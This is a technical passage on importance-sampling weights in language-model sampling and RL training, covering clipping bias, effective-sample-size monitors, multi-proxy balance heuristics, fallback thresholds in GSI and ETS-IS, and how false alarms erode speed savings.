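When scores are never negative, clipping can only lower the plain estimate. This is dangerous for a rate of harm, because the estimate may understate it. The average clipped weight measures how much weight is lost, provided that the program doesn't normalise the weights. In the example, clipping at 5 removes 45% of the total weight, so the average falls from 1 to 0.55. The share of rollouts clipped is much less informative, since it is only 1%. *Training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for the model-training library swift, lists both quantities among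 its metrics.

Clipping is common in reinforcement learning for language models, where the software that writes the texts and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that clipped weights stabilise training, even when a heavily compressed copy of the model writes the texts. This supports clipping for training updates, where less noise can be worth some bias, but it is weaker support for clipping a value that someone will read as a measurement. Even in training, clipping or discarding extreme samples only delayed the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw with old texts.

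Numerical safeguards can also distort a monitor's readings. verl's *Rollout Correction* says that the training library keeps every weight between $e^{-20}$ and $e^{20}$ before any further clipping. This rarely matters for the nearly identical models it was built for. But with 500-token rollouts at 0.05 nats per token, 76% of the weights would fall below the lower limit and be raised to the same value. In about 44% of batches of three, all the weights would then be equal, giving a perfect ESS. *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)*, from the sister library verl-omni, describes the logged mean, maximum and minimum as "post-clip" statistics.

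A program should compute its monitors from the raw log weights, before limiting, clipping or smoothing them. Pareto smoothing does this by fitting k-hat before it changes the weights. In the earlier chatbot comparison, the smoothed weights had an excellent ESS but still misranked the models.

### Training a better proxy

Using altered weights to train a better proxy is safer than using them as the final correction. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) describes such a procedure for statistical models. In each round, the program samples from the current proxy, tempers the target until the ESS reaches a chosen level, clips the remaining large weights and trains the proxy on the weighted samples. As the proxy improves, the tempered target can move closer to the real one.

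During this training, the program tempers the weights to set the effective sample size (ESS), so the ESS can't serve as a monitor. The developer can monitor the amount of tempering instead. If the program can't reduce it over many rounds, the proxy isn't approaching the target. After training, the developer can compute new, untempered weights and apply the usual checks. The training takes compute, and the proxy can't learn from it about kinds of text that never appeared in its samples.

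### Using several proxies

Rowan and Khisti broaden the proxy by using the balance heuristic to combine several small models. The heuristic puts the average of the small models' probabilities in the denominator of each weight. Suppose the strong model writes a certain kind of step 50% of the time, one small model writes it 20% of the time, and two others each write it 0.1% of the time. If each weight used only the probability from the model that wrote the draft, it would be 2.5 for a draft from the first small model and 500 for a draft from either of the others. The balance heuristic gives all of these drafts a weight of $0.5/0.0673 \approx 7.4$.

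The monitors' readings mean the same thing under this rule. The raw weights still average 1 if the small models together cover the strong model's output, and a gap they all share still lowers the average. However, the program has to score every draft under every small model.

The paper's main guarantee bounds the KL divergence between the reward-tilted target $\pi^*$ and the method's output $\tilde{\pi}$. For $N$ drafts, rewards up to $R$ and an average proxy distribution $\psi$,

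$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}) \le \log\left(\frac{e^{2\beta R}\big(\chi^2(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \psi) + 1\big)}{N} + 1\right)$$

The balance heuristic is optimal for a general version of this bound, but Rowan and Khisti point out that it doesn't necessarily minimise the divergence. At their settings ($\beta = 20$, rewards up to 1 and at most 192 drafts), the bound is at least 34.7 even for a perfect match, so the guarantee is as uninformative in practice as it was for GSI with one proxy.

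The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model as the strong model and three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as proxies, one each for mathematics, instructions and code. Ordinary GSI took all its drafts from the mathematics proxy. The table gives the share of 100 prompts solved on each benchmark, including MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

| Total drafts per step | MMLU-Pro: GSI | MMLU-Pro: balance heuristic | MATH-500: GSI | MATH-500: balance heuristic |
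|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 42% | 88% | 82% |
| 6 | 40% | 42% | 86% | 85% |
| 12 | 44% | 45% | 86% | 85% |
| 24 | 49% | 48% | 87% | 86% |
| 48 | 44% | 52% | 89% | 89% |
| 96 | 47% | 44% | 89% | 87% |
| 192 | 52% | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Average | 45.1% | 45.3% | 87.4% | 85.9% |

The gains don't exceed the noise. With 100 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.4 on MATH-500. The largest gain was 8 points, at 48 drafts, but there was also an 8-point loss at 192. Using the same prompts for both methods should reduce the noise in the differences, but the averages still show no advantage. The balance heuristic also took 3% to 10% longer per step at the two largest batch sizes, and it requires keeping three small models in memory instead of one.

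Rowan and Khisti also report higher tilted rewards on MMLU-Pro, especially for small batches. This is a sign of better drafts, but not an independent test, because the method selects for tilted reward. Replacing two thirds of the specialist's drafts with drafts from less suitable models caused little harm in the experiments. The main argument for using several proxies is that one can cover what another misses. The experiments did not test this, because they included no case where a single proxy was known to fail. All three proxies came from the same model family, so they may miss the same things.

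### Falling back to the strong model

GSI's threshold, a tilted reward of 0.5, is already a fallback rule. Rowan and Khisti adopt it and describe it as a guard against rare cases where the proxy is badly matched. Rewriting the rule in terms of the weight $w$ and the ordinary reward $r$ shows what it detects. GSI accepts a draft when

$$w \ge e^{20\,(0.5 - r)}$$

A draft with a perfect reward fails only if the proxy is more than 22,026 times as likely to write it as the strong model is. A draft with a reward of 0.5 passes if its weight is at least 1, meaning the strong model is at least as likely to write it as the proxy is. A draft with a reward of 0.3 passes if its weight is at least 55, so the very heavy drafts that signal weight collapse tend to pass.

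The rule also almost never detects texts missing from the proxy's output. If the proxy covers only 10% of what the strong model would write, and matches it within that part, every draft in a typical batch has a weight of 0.1. That weight lowers a draft's tilted reward by only 0.115, so a draft with an ordinary reward of 0.8 easily passes. That draft would set off the alarm only if the proxy covered less than 0.25% of the strong model's output.

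The threshold is more useful as a check on individual steps. It caught the rounding error described earlier, and removing the threshold lowered accuracy. But Geuter and colleagues also show a correct step that GSI rejected, with a tilted reward of 0.412, because the strong model would have worded it differently. On science questions, the threshold let several nonsensical steps through. A better coverage alarm would use the average raw weight of all the drafts, which GSI could compute from numbers it already has. With 16 drafts and a chi-square divergence of 1.48, the chance that this average is 0.1 or less is at most 7%, by the inequality in the section on coverage.

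A fallback triggered by a low ESS can bias the estimate downward. In the earlier example of two candidates, candidate A's three rollouts usually all have a weight of 0.101, and about 3% of batches contain one with a weight of 90. An ESS alarm catches only those 3%. If the strong model then replaces the flagged rollouts, only the underestimates remain, and the average estimate falls from the correct value to about 13% of it. An alarm on the average weight would catch the other 97%.

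Xiong and colleagues decide in advance to have the larger model write its own rollouts on the hard benchmarks. This requires no access to weights and no alarm at each step, and it completely removes the mismatch for those problems. But the choice is coarse because it uses the slower method for easy problems in a hard benchmark and not for difficult problems elsewhere.

Under the balance heuristic, the strong model can act as one of the proxies and write, say, a tenth of all rollouts, a compromise that Rowan and Khisti don't test. The average proxy probability of any text is then at least a tenth of the strong model's, so no weight can exceed 10. If 90% of the strong model's texts are of a kind that the small model almost never writes, a batch of 1,000 rollouts will still contain about 90 of that kind. In the worst case, the estimate is roughly as precise as one from the strong model's 100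 rollouts alone. With only three rollouts per candidate, however, the strong model would have to write at least one of them, which is a third of the total.

### Withholding the estimate

A developer can also decline to report an estimate. This takes no further compute and leaves the raw weights available for inspection. A steering program still has to choose a candidate, but in ETS-IS it can pick one at random, which amounts to not steering at that step.

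Withholding estimates is riskier in an evaluation, because alarms don't occur at random. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and a monitor flags 100 of them. The strong model answers the flagged prompts harmfully 5% of the time and the others 0.1% of the time. The true average is 0.59%, but leaving out the flagged prompts gives 0.1%, about a sixth of that. The developer should report how many estimates are missing and how much they could change the average. If nothing is known about the flagged prompts, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.09% to 10.09%. That range is wide enough to justify some strong-model rollouts on the flagged prompts.

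A rule can also withhold too much. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, a method that discards texts with extreme weights discarded every text, leaving nothing to train on.

### How alarms use up the saving

Suppose a proxy-based method takes a fraction $c$ of the time the strong model would need, and a monitor sends a share $a$ of the steps back to the strong model. The method then takes a fraction $c + a$ of that time, because the proxy has already run when the alarm goes off. The saving disappears when $a$ reaches $1 - c$.

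We can estimate this limit for GSI from the published times. In the table, we assume that a rejected step takes as long as an average step from the strong model, and that more rejections wouldn't change the number of steps.

| Model pair, drafts per step | Steps rejected | Time saved per problem | Rejection rate at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 4 | 23% | 22% | 44% |
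| Qwen2.5-Math, 16 | 18% | 17% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 64 | 16% | 1% | 16% |
| Qwen3, 4 | 12% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 16 | 9% | 26% | 32% |
| Qwen3, 64 | 7% | 22% | 26% |

The alarm could be made stricter for the Qwen3 pair, partly because its strong model is much larger than its proxy, but not for the Qwen2.5-Math pair with 64 drafts.

ETS-IS can repeat fewer steps before it loses its speed advantage, because Li and colleagues report time savings of only 14% on GSM8K and 4% on GPQA at identical settings. If each alarm repeats the whole step, the saving disappears once alarms affect that share of the steps, though reusing the candidates would raise these limits slightly. An ESS alarm on batches of three goes off for about 10% of candidates even with ten-token rollouts, where the weights are still usable. If one alarm among 15 candidates triggers the fallback, 79% of steps go back to the strong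 model, and the program takes about 65% longer than plain ETS on GSM8K.

Even a much better monitor can lose most of the saving to false alarms if real failures are rare. Suppose the weights collapse at 2% of steps, and the monitor detects 90% of these cases but also flags 10% of healthy steps. It then goes off at 11.6% of steps, and only about one alarm in six is real. On GSM8K, the saving falls from 14% to less than 3%. If the monitor flags only 1% of healthy steps and detects the same share of failures, it goes off at 2.8% of steps, and about two thirds of the alarms are real. The saving is then still 11%.
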